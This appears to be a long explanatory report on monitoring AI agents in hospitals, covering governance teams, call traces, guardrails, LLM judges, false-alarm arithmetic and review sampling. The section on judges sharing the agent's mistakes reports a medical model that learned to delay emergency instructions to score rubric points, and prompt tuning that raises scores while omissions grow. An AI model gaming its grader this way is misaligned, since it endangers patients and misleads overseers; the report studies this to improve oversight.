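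Twenty calls a day is a small sample. At the rates Hippocratic AI reported for its own calls, a random twenty would include a call that needed a nurse's attention only about once a week. Reviewers would do better to pick some calls deliberately, such as those in which the patient mentioned pain.

### Separating the team that runs the agent from the team that oversees it

In the plan above, the clinical owner may have to report problems with a project that they championed. To address this, Duke-Margolis proposes two teams. The deployment team, which includes the business owner and the technology owner, documents the known risks, rates the severity and likelihood of each, and writes the monitoring plan. A governance team then reviews the plan, asks for changes where necessary and reports to the hospital's AI governance body. Joyce and colleagues say the two teams should avoid sharing members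 if possible.

The separation is less strict after launch. Joyce and colleagues found that health systems differ on which team tracks the metrics and investigates safety events, and they ask only that the responsibility be clear. That flexibility is realistic, but it weakens the separation. If the deployment team does the monitoring, the governance team should at least see the underlying numbers, because a monthly summary written by the agent's supporters is likely to be biased in its favor.

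The white paper also recommends a central, searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in the organisation. Each entry gives the tool's purpose, intended users, conditions for use and the person accountable for it. Many health systems already keep such lists, and some include the model version, known risks and monitoring practices. With an inventory, a hospital can look up which of its agents use a model that a supplier plans to retire, and the safety office can find out whom to contact when a nurse reports a strange call. Entries have to stay current for this to work, and Joyce and colleagues tell hospitals to reassign accountability whenever the accountable person changes jobs.

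Tools with many uses are harder to put on a list. A deployment team is supposed to define the range of uses for such a tool and assess its safety across that range, but staff may find others. Duke's Scout, for example, answers a clinician's questions about one patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) uses Scout's logs to study which tasks staff request and which become routine. A governance team could use the same kind of log to find uses that it never assessed.

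These recommendations come from a September 2025 workshop, which a Hippocratic AI executive attended, and from conversations with health systems, AI companies and regulators. The paper presents Duke Health's AI governance programme as an example, and one of the paper's three authors works in that programme. At Duke, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, and staff can flag AI involvement in an ordinary safety report. The paper has no data on whether hospitals with separate teams harm fewer patients.

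Its other main example, Bryan Health, has put more work into approving tools than into monitoring them after launch. Five groups, covering clinical matters, IT and security, law, quality and data, have each written a 12-question assessment for proposed tools. Bryan Health is still defining its monitoring criteria.

A hospital with dozens of tools and owners needs a shared place to see the monitoring results. Vanderbilt University Medical Center designed one, the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS). "Algorithmovigilance" adapts "pharmacovigilance", which means watching medicines for side effects after they go on sale. Embi, who helped design VAMOS, proposed the term in 2021, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*.

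*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of VAMOS, a system for monitoring AI models in health care. The team held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, then interviewed eight people about a working version. Users wanted performance dashboards, summaries that expand to show more detail, and a separate page for each model. The hardest part was supporting people in different parts of the health system who had to follow a problem and respond to it together. The study did not test whether VAMOS helps users catch a failing model sooner.

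### England's clinical safety officer

In England, two National Health Service (NHS) standards require organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and clinics that use it. The officer must be a registered clinician with training in clinical risk management. Each organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could hurt a patient and the steps that reduce each risk. The officer approves a written safety case, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

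For the phone agent, this would mean one named clinician at the vendor and another at the hospital. Each would have a professional registration to protect, which is a stronger incentive than being listed in a governance chart. The vendor's engineers would also be able to discuss disagreements with someone who has treated patients.

Having clinical safety staff doesn't guarantee good monitoring. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist that an NHS trust developed after it introduced AI to detect fractures. Clinical safety staff, radiologists, nurses, data scientists and others wrote it together. They based the items on gaps that had kept recurring in the trust's own AI projects, including gaps in monitoring.

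### How many hospitals monitor their AI

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites a 2024 national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% did some monitoring after they put AI into use. Most of those hospitals had no continuous check for drift, a change over time that makes earlier test results unreliable. The review also reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. If both percentages refer to the same hospitals, at least 5.5% monitored their AI without evaluating its accuracy.

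The review calls 47.4% a majority, which it isn't, so its other details may be wrong too. In these figures, a yearly check could count as monitoring just as a daily one would. Few of the hospitals could have had phone agents in 2024, so the survey is weak evidence of how well hospitals monitor those agents now.

More recent surveys are smaller and mostly cover topics other than monitoring. The Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS Research interviewed 27 US health care leaders in May and June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Of the organisations that had deployed other companies' AI tools, 92% had evaluated them. That figure can't be read as a monitoring rate, because some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow was effective, while others meant assessing accuracy, bias and drift over time. Only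 44% had a dedicated testing environment, and just one leader described their organisation's AI strategy as advanced.

Yesil (2026) wrote in a November article, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, that a review of 12 studies had found none that reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after deployment. The article neither names the review nor links to it, so the claim is hard to assess. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show that deployment ends clinician oversight. A study of how a team built and tested a model may leave out what happened later, and clinicians judge every recommendation made by Stanford's referral tool.

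Still, the claim fits a wider pattern of neglect. Evans (2026) finds limitations in how guidelines and frameworks for clinical decision support software cover the involvement of health professionals. Evans also cites a review which found that guidelines and frameworks for medical AI cover stakeholder engagement very little. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) says that theoretical work on governing clinical AI is plentiful but working examples are rare.

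An organisation can monitor a tool and still miss its errors. One project followed an AI scribe across 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits, measuring documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A trial of two scribes with 238 physicians also focused on efficiency. It reported occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic method for studying them. Time savings are easier to measure than accuracy, and are usually why hospitals buy scribes.

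### What the work costs

Few budgets for this work have been published, but a rough calculation shows that reviewers' time is a large expense. If a nurse needs ten minutes to listen to a call and grade it, reviewing all 10,000 of the phone agent's daily calls would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 nurses on eight-hour shifts, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* adds that clinicians who have to review every message get tired and make mistakes.

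The plan above takes far less time. Listening to 20 calls a day takes three hours and 20 minutes. If 3% of patients return to hospital within a week of their call, the clinical owner also has nine traces a day to read, which takes another hour and a half. The total is nearly five hours of clinical time a day for one agent at one hospital, not counting the time to write reports or fix faults. A large hospital could staff this for one agent, but a hospital with 15 agents would want to know which of them could be monitored less.

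Expert review by clinicians is expensive. When asked how Stanford pays for it at scale, Keyes said that clinicians' hourly rates were higher than his audience would guess. He had no general solution, but noted that a hospital can require clinicians who use its tools to give feedback in return. IHI says that most health systems lack the staff and funding to monitor comprehensively, and that linking a model to outcomes such as deaths or readmissions takes especially large amounts of time and expertise. In the KLAS interviews, 11 of the 27 leaders named limited resources, budget, time or talent as a main obstacle to their AI strategy.

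Hospitals could share some of the cost of monitoring. Joyce and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations and reports back to each one. A group of hospitals can spot a declining tool sooner than any of them could alone, because it has more cases. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested whether a shared monitoring service was feasible, though only in simulation. Radiology is a good place to start, since many hospitals use similar tools on similar images. Phone agents with different instructions at every hospital would be harder to compare, but their vendor could pool results across its customers.

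### Does the checking fall on nurses?

A hospital can also avoid paying for monitoring by leaving it to the staff who happen to use the tools. Wells and Park (2026) argue in *AI Comes for Nursing* that this is already happening. Their report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, opens with a fictional nurse called Susan, whose night shift combines the experiences of real nurses. Susan encounters at least eight AI technologies, including an on-screen "AI nurse" that can't understand a patient's accent, and she spends part of the shift looking for errors in AI summaries and AI-generated orders.

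Wells and Park built an inventory of such tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, then refined it after a workshop. They examined three tools in depth, for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. They conclude that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. These methods are good at revealing work that managers don't see, but they can't show how common that work is or how much of a typical shift it takes up. A composite character's shift will also have more problems than most nurses' shifts do.

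A survey in March 2026 gives some evidence of confusion about responsibility. Ipsos polled 203 physicians and 152 nurses for Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells information products to clinicians. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Of those, only 22%, or about 6% of everyone polled, were aware of policies setting out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. The confusion isn't limited to nurses, who were more likely than physicians to know of a policy (36% against 21%).

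Nurses should be involved in monitoring because they notice things that a data scientist would miss, and this is the best argument against Wells and Park. Nurses have also always caught other people's mistakes, including doctors'. But neither is a reason for the work to be unpaid or to take time away from patients. Joyce and colleagues reasonably say that safety measures should avoid placing an undue burden on staff, but this is hard to check. A hospital could check it by adding a column to its monitoring plan for the hours that each task takes and the budget that pays for them. For the phone agent, the plan would then show that the five hours a day are most of a nurse's shift, and the hospital would have to decide which nurse does the work.

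## How does software check what an agent says and does?

If a nurse listens to 20 of a hospital's 300 daily calls, software has to check the other 280. It can check them before the agent's words or actions take effect, during the call, or after the call has ended. One call by the invented phone agent shows what each kind of check needs. The patient is 71 and went home two days ago with a new blood thinner. Halfway through the call, she mentions that she feels dizzy and her stools have turned black, which can mean bleeding in the gut.

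### One call and its trace

| Time | What happens | What the trace should hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The vendor's software dials the patient | Versions of the model, its instructions and the speech software |
| 10:03 | The patient gives her name and date of birth | Recording, transcript and result of the identity check |
| 10:03 | The agent requests the discharge summary and medicines list | Both tool calls, the permission that allowed them, and the exact text that came back |
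| 10:05 | The patient mentions dizziness and black stools | Her words, the agent's draft reply and the result of each check on that draft |
| 10:06 | The agent transfers the call to a nurse | The reason, the time the nurse answered and the summary the nurse received |
| 10:14 | The agent files a symptom report | The tool call and the records system's confirmation |

Someone investigating a call that went wrong will need every item in the last column. Without version numbers, an engineer can't tell whether yesterday's edit to the instructions made the agent miss a symptom. The trace must include the medicines list as the agent received it, because the hospital may correct the list the next day. A record of permissions shows whether the agent's account should have been able to change a dose.

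A transcript alone wouldn't show that the agent had promised Thursday but booked Friday. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, point out that an agent can reach a correct final answer by an unsafe path, so whoever checks the agent may need to see what it did as well as what it said.

A good trace also lets software check the order of events. *INSURE-Dial* (2026) describes agents that phone insurers to confirm drug coverage and must follow an ordered audit checklist, which includes logging who answered. *All Required, In Order* (2026) proposes two tests for such calls. The first checks whether every required phase took place, and the second checks whether each phase began only after the ones it depends on had finished. The second test would catch the phone agent reading out the medicines list before asking for a date of birth.

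### How HIPAA shapes the log

The audit-control standard in HIPAA, the US law on the privacy and security of health data, requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The standard doesn't list which events to log, and it doesn't mention prompts or model versions. A vendor could probably meet it by logging who opened which record, and still be unable to work out why the agent missed a symptom.

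The minimum-necessary standard requires reasonable efforts to limit the use and disclosure of patient data to what is needed for a given purpose. It exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, so the nurse who takes the handover can receive the whole conversation. The exemption doesn't cover people who review calls for quality or fix faults. An engineer investigating dropped connections needs times and error codes, but not what the patient said about their stools. A nurse who grades the call needs the words and the medicines list, but rarely the home address.

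A monitoring system should store a full trace and restrict who can open each part of it. Grow Therapy, the US company behind the coaching tool in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, lets only designated quality staff and the patient's own therapist read individual conversations. The trace is patient data, so the system also has to log who reads it. Removing the patient's name from a recording doesn't make it anonymous, because HIPAA counts a voice print as an identifier.

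An automated judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria, is one more system with access to patient data. If the judge runs on another company's model, the transcript goes to that company, and the vendor needs a business associate agreement with it. Sometimes the data can't be sent to another company at all. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested whether judges favour their own model's answers on four clinical tasks but had to leave out a fifth, because the researchers could not send its emergency-room cases to outside companies' models.

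### Before, during and after the call

At 10:05 the model drafts a reply to the patient: "Some dizziness is normal after a hospital stay. Are you taking your tablets?" A guardrail is a check that can block or change this draft before the synthetic voice speaks it. A simple guardrail searches what the patient just said for phrases that always require a nurse, finds "black stools" and transfers the call to a nurse instead of letting the voice speak the draft. A guardrail has to finish within a natural pause in the conversation, which rules out slow checks.

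Guardrails on tool calls are easier to build because callers don't notice an extra half-second delay. The records system can block every attempt to edit the medicines list. This is much safer than instructing the model not to edit it, because the block works even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

A live monitor follows the whole conversation, so it can catch a problem that builds up over several minutes, which a guardrail that checks one reply at a time will miss. Grow Therapy's tool sends each message to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply, and the other checks for signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the second model detects a serious concern, the software pauses the chat, shows crisis resources and alerts the therapist, who decides whether to restore access. For milder concerns, the software checks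 in with the person, for example by asking whether they feel safe at home.

Clinicians who reviewed Grow Therapy's conversations found that the monitor was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The company adjusted the thresholds and says this reduced needless interruptions without causing the monitor to miss more real crises. The claim is hard to assess because the company gives no figures and employs three of the paper's five authors. A phone agent would face the same problem with a patient who is anxious and short of breath, but wrongly dismissing those symptoms could mean missing a blood clot in the lung.

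After the call, there is time for a judge to read the whole trace, compare the symptom report with what the patient said, and check that each promise has a matching tool call. The vendor should run the judge within minutes on any call that could be an emergency, so that a nurse can phone back in time to help. Checks on tone or completeness can wait until night. Grow Therapy scores every conversation in this way. Its clinicians read the conversations selected by score and a random sample of the rest.

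### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and language-model judges

Any of these checks can use a fixed rule, a classifier or a language model. A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as "needs a nurse" and "doesn't need a nurse".

| Method | Suits | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Doses, permissions, required steps, the age of a test result | The patient says "it looks like tar" and the rule lists only "black stools" |
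| Trained classifier | One narrow question that comes up thousands of times | Callers or symptoms that were rare in its training examples |
| Language-model judge | Questions that need interpretation, such as whether the advice fitted this patient | Missing information, small changes in wording, and errors it has in common with the agent |

Abou Mrad and colleagues note that a fixed rule can check dose arithmetic or whether a record reached a required state, without needing a judge. Rules also give the same result every time. But a rule that sends patients with black stools to a nurse would also send those whose stools are black because they take iron tablets. Someone can add an exception for iron, but a rule with hundreds of exceptions becomes hard to understand.

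Judges handle unusual phrasing better but depend heavily on the wording of their instructions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A vendor's report that "the judge found few errors" therefore means little without the instructions. Updating the judge's underlying model can also shift its results, which makes trends over time harder to follow.

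### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 20 of the agent's 10,000 daily calls (0.2%) contain a serious problem. The judge flags 90% of the calls that have a serious problem (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of the sound calls unflagged (its specificity).

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 200 | 218 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,780 | 9,782 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

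Only 18 of the 218 flags, or about 8%, are real. The judge is fairly accurate, but sound calls are so common that the 2% it wrongly flags far outnumber the problems. Raising sensitivity to 99% would barely change the share of flags that are real. Raising specificity to 99.5% would cut the false alarms to 50 and make about a quarter of the flags real.

Reviewing only the flagged calls still saves nurses a lot of time. At ten minutes a call, the 218 flagged calls take about 36 hours to review, compared with 1,670 hours for all the calls. A hospital with 300 calls a day would get six or seven flags a day, and about one every two days would be real. But nurses who find nothing in eleven of every twelve flags may start to skim.

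Overall agreement with clinicians is a poor measure of such a judge, because a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.8% of calls, while the one in the table is right about 98%. A buyer should ask for the sensitivity and specificity separately, and for the number of real problems used to calculate the sensitivity.

### Recovering the true rate

The judge flags 2.2% of calls, eleven times the true rate of problems. A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening can undo this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. The flagged calls consist of real problems that the judge caught and sound calls that it wrongly flagged:

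flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.02176 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00176 ÷ 0.88 = 0.002, which matches the 20 calls.

In practice, nobody knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, and when a problem is rare, a small error in specificity can change the estimate greatly. If the true specificity were 97.9% and the vendor assumed 98%, the formula would give 31 problem calls instead of 20. If the true specificity were 98.2%, it would give a negative number.

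*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. (The paper counts a correct answer as the positive result, so sensitivity and specificity swap places there.) Suppose nurses grade 1,000 sound calls to measure the judge's specificity. Under the paper's variance formula, the estimate for the phone agent would then range from zero to about 120 problem calls a day, which is too wide to be useful. Estimating the number from nurses' grades of 1,000 random calls, without the judge, would give a much narrower range.

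The correction works better for common faults. If 20% of symptom reports were incomplete, the same judge and 1,000 graded reports would give a narrower range than the nurses' grades alone. For rare, serious problems, it makes more sense to have nurses check the flags, then divide the number they confirm by the judge's sensitivity. Here, 18 confirmed flags divided by 0.9 also gives 20. This method still requires a decent estimate of how many problems the judge misses.

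*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula can give biased results when a vendor measures the judge's accuracy once and then uses that measurement to compare an old and a new version of the agent. This happens if the judge is better at spotting the old version's mistakes. The bias is worst with a weak judge, because the formula's denominator is then small and magnifies every error.

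### How judges compare with clinicians

Judges do best on narrow questions with a clear answer in the text. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges extracted diagnoses from written answers and decided whether a model had repeated a clinician's opinion. According to the one clinician who checked their work, at least 95% of what they reported was right, and they found at least 96% of what they should have.

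*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a Mayo Clinic study, tested a judge on a system closer to the phone agent. It compared the judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges in which 112 patients asked an AI assistant about their procedures. The judge and the physicians agreed on 93.1% of the exchanges when sorting them into four classes. When judging only whether a response was correct, the judge had a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 90.2%. The study probably counts a correct response as the positive result, in which case the judge caught about 90% of the wrong responses and rejected 5.4% of the right ones. That is a good result, but at those rates, if 20 of 10,000 calls had serious problems, the judge would flag 18 of them along with about 540 calls that had none.

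*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between language model judges and experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, rubrics and models. A judge's value for monitoring depends on which errors it makes when it disagrees with experts.

LLM judges can miss omissions in clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing a single error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact that the conversation had established, and in 202 they added or altered one. They measured how often each of eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The rates were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and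 optimising the prompt automatically did not solve the problem.

The judge probably misses omissions because they leave no text to find fault with. Detection improved when the researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check each one against the note. One version of this caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones. Another caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions. Fox works for Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools, but the study's main finding is unfavorable to such tools. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly report that judges separated complete from incomplete answers to patients at close to chance.

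For the phone agent, this suggests giving the judge a list of symptoms. The software would extract every symptom the patient mentioned, and the judge would check whether each one appears in the report and whether it should have led to a handover. This would probably work better than simply asking the judge whether the agent missed anything.

Judges can also be too lenient about safety. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of a decision-support system for children's medicine in which judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale. When asked for a pass or fail instead, the same judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. At that rate, a judge would catch at most two of the phone agent's 20 daily problems.

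*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested how four models reply when a patient leaves out information, a problem phone agents face constantly. The study cut the second half of the last message in 50 health conversations and gave replies credit for acknowledging the gap or asking a question. On a sample of 50 replies, four judges gave credit to between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians gave credit to 52% and 70%, so one clinician fell within the judges' range. The study is small, and many of the cut messages were still answerable, so it is better evidence that graders differ than that judges are always more lenient than doctors.

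Ranking systems against each other is a different task, and AI judges are only partly reliable at it. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared four AI systems' answers to 620 real questions from doctors. Three of the models then made the same comparisons as judges. They generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the others. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the judges' average scores ran from −0.2 to 0.47. With only four systems to rank, one swap changes the score a lot. Still, a vendor choosing between two mediocre versions of an agent shouldn't rely on a judge to pick the better one.

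Results also vary by task for the same model. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* compared eight models with physicians on five tasks, using the physicians' agreement with one another as the standard. On emergency-room cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time, against 88% among the physicians themselves. On questions about managing a patient, the figures were 84% and 95%. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. Based on similar findings, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

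Clinicians' judgments also vary. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's flags mattered. In *PatientAgentBench*, a panel of models came within one point of clinicians on 79–93% of scores, while clinicians came within one point of each other on 63–93%. The panel did worst on clinical safety. A hospital therefore needs several clinicians to grade the same calls before it can tell whether a judge is wrong or merely agrees with some clinicians and not others.

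### Two systems for monitoring brain-bleed detection

Radiology has the most concrete tests of automated monitoring because hospitals already use software to check brain scans for bleeding. This software gives a yes-or-no answer, so the monitor's mistakes are easy to count.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built at Stanford for a commercial AI tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. The monitor needs no access to the tool's inner workings. The researchers trained five models of different designs to do the same job as the tool, and each scan goes to the tool and to all five models. The radiologist can judge how far to trust the tool by how many of the models agree with it. The researchers ran the system on 2,919 scans.

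| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The monitor is clearly informative, since the tool was wrong in about 9% of the scans where all five models agreed with it and in 35% of the others. But hospitals should worry about the 138 scans in the top right, where the tool was wrong and all five models agreed with it, because nothing would have prompted a second look. These scans make up nearly a quarter of the tool's errors and include 21 of the 60 bleeds that it missed.

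Alerts were also more useful when bleeds were more common. When 30% of patients had a bleed, warning radiologists about doubtful "no bleed" results could improve accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms on 1.1% of cases. When 5% had a bleed, the warnings could improve accuracy by only 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4% of cases. These gains assume that a radiologist who gets a warning corrects the error, which the study didn't test.

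Copying this for a phone agent would mean training several classifiers on a question such as "does this patient need a nurse now?", which takes many labelled calls. The Stanford monitor's full training set held 18,370 scans, and gains levelled off after about 10,000. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were scarce in the training data.

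The second system needs no separate labelling because it uses reports that doctors already write. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, took 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals that used a commercial bleed detector. Nine language models classified the conclusion of each radiologist's report by whether it described a bleed. The researchers then graded the detector against the majority answer. Eight of the models were freely available and ran on local computers, which kept the reports away from outside companies.

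Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports and set aside 236 as incomplete or too ambiguous. On the remaining 1,490, the best free model found 85% of the bleeds and correctly identified 72% of the reports without one. The smallest model did no better than chance. These are modest results for a yes-or-no question, though the sample was mostly difficult cases, where the models and the detector disagreed. Some of the errors came from the prompt, which used the word "intracranial" without defining it, so models often counted scalp swelling as a bleed.

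The paper concludes that a group of models is more reliable than one, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. The detector's results matched the nine-model majority better than they matched GPT-4o alone (0.57 against 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), which doesn't prove that the majority was closer to the truth.

The idea still applies well to the phone agent. When a patient returns to the emergency department, a doctor writes down what happened, and a model could use that note to check whether the patient had described the same symptom to the agent. The note would be a better reference for this check than the agent's own report.

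### When the judge makes the agent's mistakes

A second check helps most when it fails on different calls from the first. If the agent misses 20 emergencies and the judge independently catches 90% of them, two get through. If both misinterpret the same phrases, far more than two will get through, and the judge's reports will show few problems.

The simplest error that an agent and its judge can share comes from the transcript. If speech recognition turns "black stools" into "back stools", the agent and a judge that reads the transcript both read the wrong words. Only a check on the audio can find the mistake. This is a strong reason to let some reviewers and some software work from the recording, despite the privacy risk of keeping it. The brain-bleed studies had a similar problem, because the radiologists in the 14 hospitals saw the detector's result before they wrote the reports later used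 to grade it.

Shared training is harder to deal with. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google employees, recommends a judge from a different model family than the system it grades. That seems right, if incomplete. The chatbots that Draelos and colleagues tested mostly failed on different questions, and GPT-5.5 notably preferred its own answers in Feng and colleagues' comparison. Afrasyab also found that judges tended to favour their own company's model. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* found no systematic sign of the same bias in three leading models, so its size probably depends on the task and the model.

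Adding more judges doesn't reliably help. Feng and colleagues' panel of models matched the physicians' rankings of the systems no more closely than the better single judges did, and its average score was −0.07. In the children's medicine study, judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. A hospital should therefore not treat agreement among three judges as three independent opinions.

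The problem gets worse when the vendor uses the judge to improve the agent. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, the note passes. A team that then keeps whichever prompt scores highest may make the omission more common while the agent's scores rise, even without retraining the model.

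There is some evidence of it in medical models. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a model earned points for each item on a list. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate when judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. The study did not measure harm to patients, and Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that much of this research has not been peer reviewed yet.

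They propose testing each changed system against the one it would replace, on cases that weren't used to develop it. The assessors would not know which system produced each answer or how the judge scored it. For the phone agent, the hospital could use its own 100 test calls, as long as the vendor never sees them. Once the vendor starts adjusting the agent to pass those calls, the hospital's nurses will have to write new ones.

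## How many cases must people review?

The number of cases depends on how rare an error the hospital wants to rule out. If nurses listen to 250 randomly chosen calls and find nothing wrong, the agent could still be mishandling up to about 1.2% of its calls. For the invented phone agent, which handles 10,000 calls a day, that would be 120 mishandled calls a day. To rule out an error that happens once in 100,000 calls, nurses would have to review about 300,000 calls and find no errors.

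### What people add to automatic checks

Nurses should listen to some calls even if an automated judge reads them all, partly to learn the true error rate. The judge's count includes false alarms and leaves out the problems it missed. Nurses' grades are also the standard for measuring the judge. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues consider expert grades essential for this, but warn that inconsistent grading can carry over into the judge.

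Measuring how many problems the judge catches requires grading many calls. If 20 of every 10,000 calls have a serious problem, nurses would have to grade about 25,000 randomly chosen calls to find 50. Test calls written by the hospital's nurses are a faster source, but they contain only the problems somebody thought of.

People also notice failures that the judge's criteria don't cover. Suppose a patient tells the agent that she is cutting her blood thinner tablets in half to make them last. The judge checks only whether she reported symptoms and whether she takes a tablet every day, so it passes the call. A nurse would notice the half doses at once, and the vendor could then add them to the criteria. The review form therefore needs a space for anything that worried the nurse, as well as boxes for scores.

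### Which calls to pick

In a random sample, every call has the same chance of selection, so the share of bad calls in the sample is a fair estimate of the share overall. But most calls are fine, so reviewers find problems slowly. At 20 serious problems per 10,000 calls, a nurse who listens to 20 random calls a day would hear one about once every 25 days.

Calls that the judge has flagged are a much better place to look for problems to fix, but reviewers can't calculate an error rate from them. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 calls a day. On Monday, 20 of them have problems, and the judge flags 18 of those along with 200 sound calls. Overnight, a software update makes the agent miss a particular symptom in another 100 calls a day, and the judge misses it too. Nurses who check only the flagged calls will find 18 real problems among 218 calls on both days, even though the true rate has risen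 from 0.2% to 1.2%.

Complaints and safety reports can also miss problems. Joyce and colleagues note that staff may fail to report an event or blame the wrong cause, and that a patient's report may not mention AI. A hospital should read every report, but a month without any is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

A sample weighted by risk takes a larger share of calls from the groups where an error would matter most. It can still give an overall error rate if the hospital records each call's chance of selection. Suppose patients mention pain, bleeding or breathlessness in 1,000 of a day's 10,000 calls. Nurses review 100 of those calls and 100 of the other 9,000, and find three problems among the riskier calls and one among the rest. Each problem in the riskier group represents 10 calls, and the problem in the other group represents 90. The estimate is 3 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 120 problem calls,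 or 1.2%. Dividing the four problems by the 200 reviews would give 2%.

Most of that estimate comes from one call in the low-risk group, so it is very uncertain. A hospital that mainly wants to catch dangerous mistakes should accept this uncertainty, but one that wants to know whether the agent is getting worse needs to review more randomly selected calls.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent mishandles a share *p* of its calls. The chance that one random call is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random calls are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run of *n* calls would happen only 5% of the time:

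(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the phone agent, at ten minutes a review.

| Random reviews, all clean | Upper bound on the error rate | Bad calls this allows | Reviewers' time |
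|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 a day | 42 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 a day | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day | 5,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days | 50,000 hours |

The last row shows how many cases people would have to review to support a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000. The phone agent makes that many calls in a month, and a hospital whose nurses listen to 20 calls a day would need 41 years to review them. Pieces Technologies, a US vendor of AI-written clinical summaries, advertised an error rate that low before its settlement with Texas.

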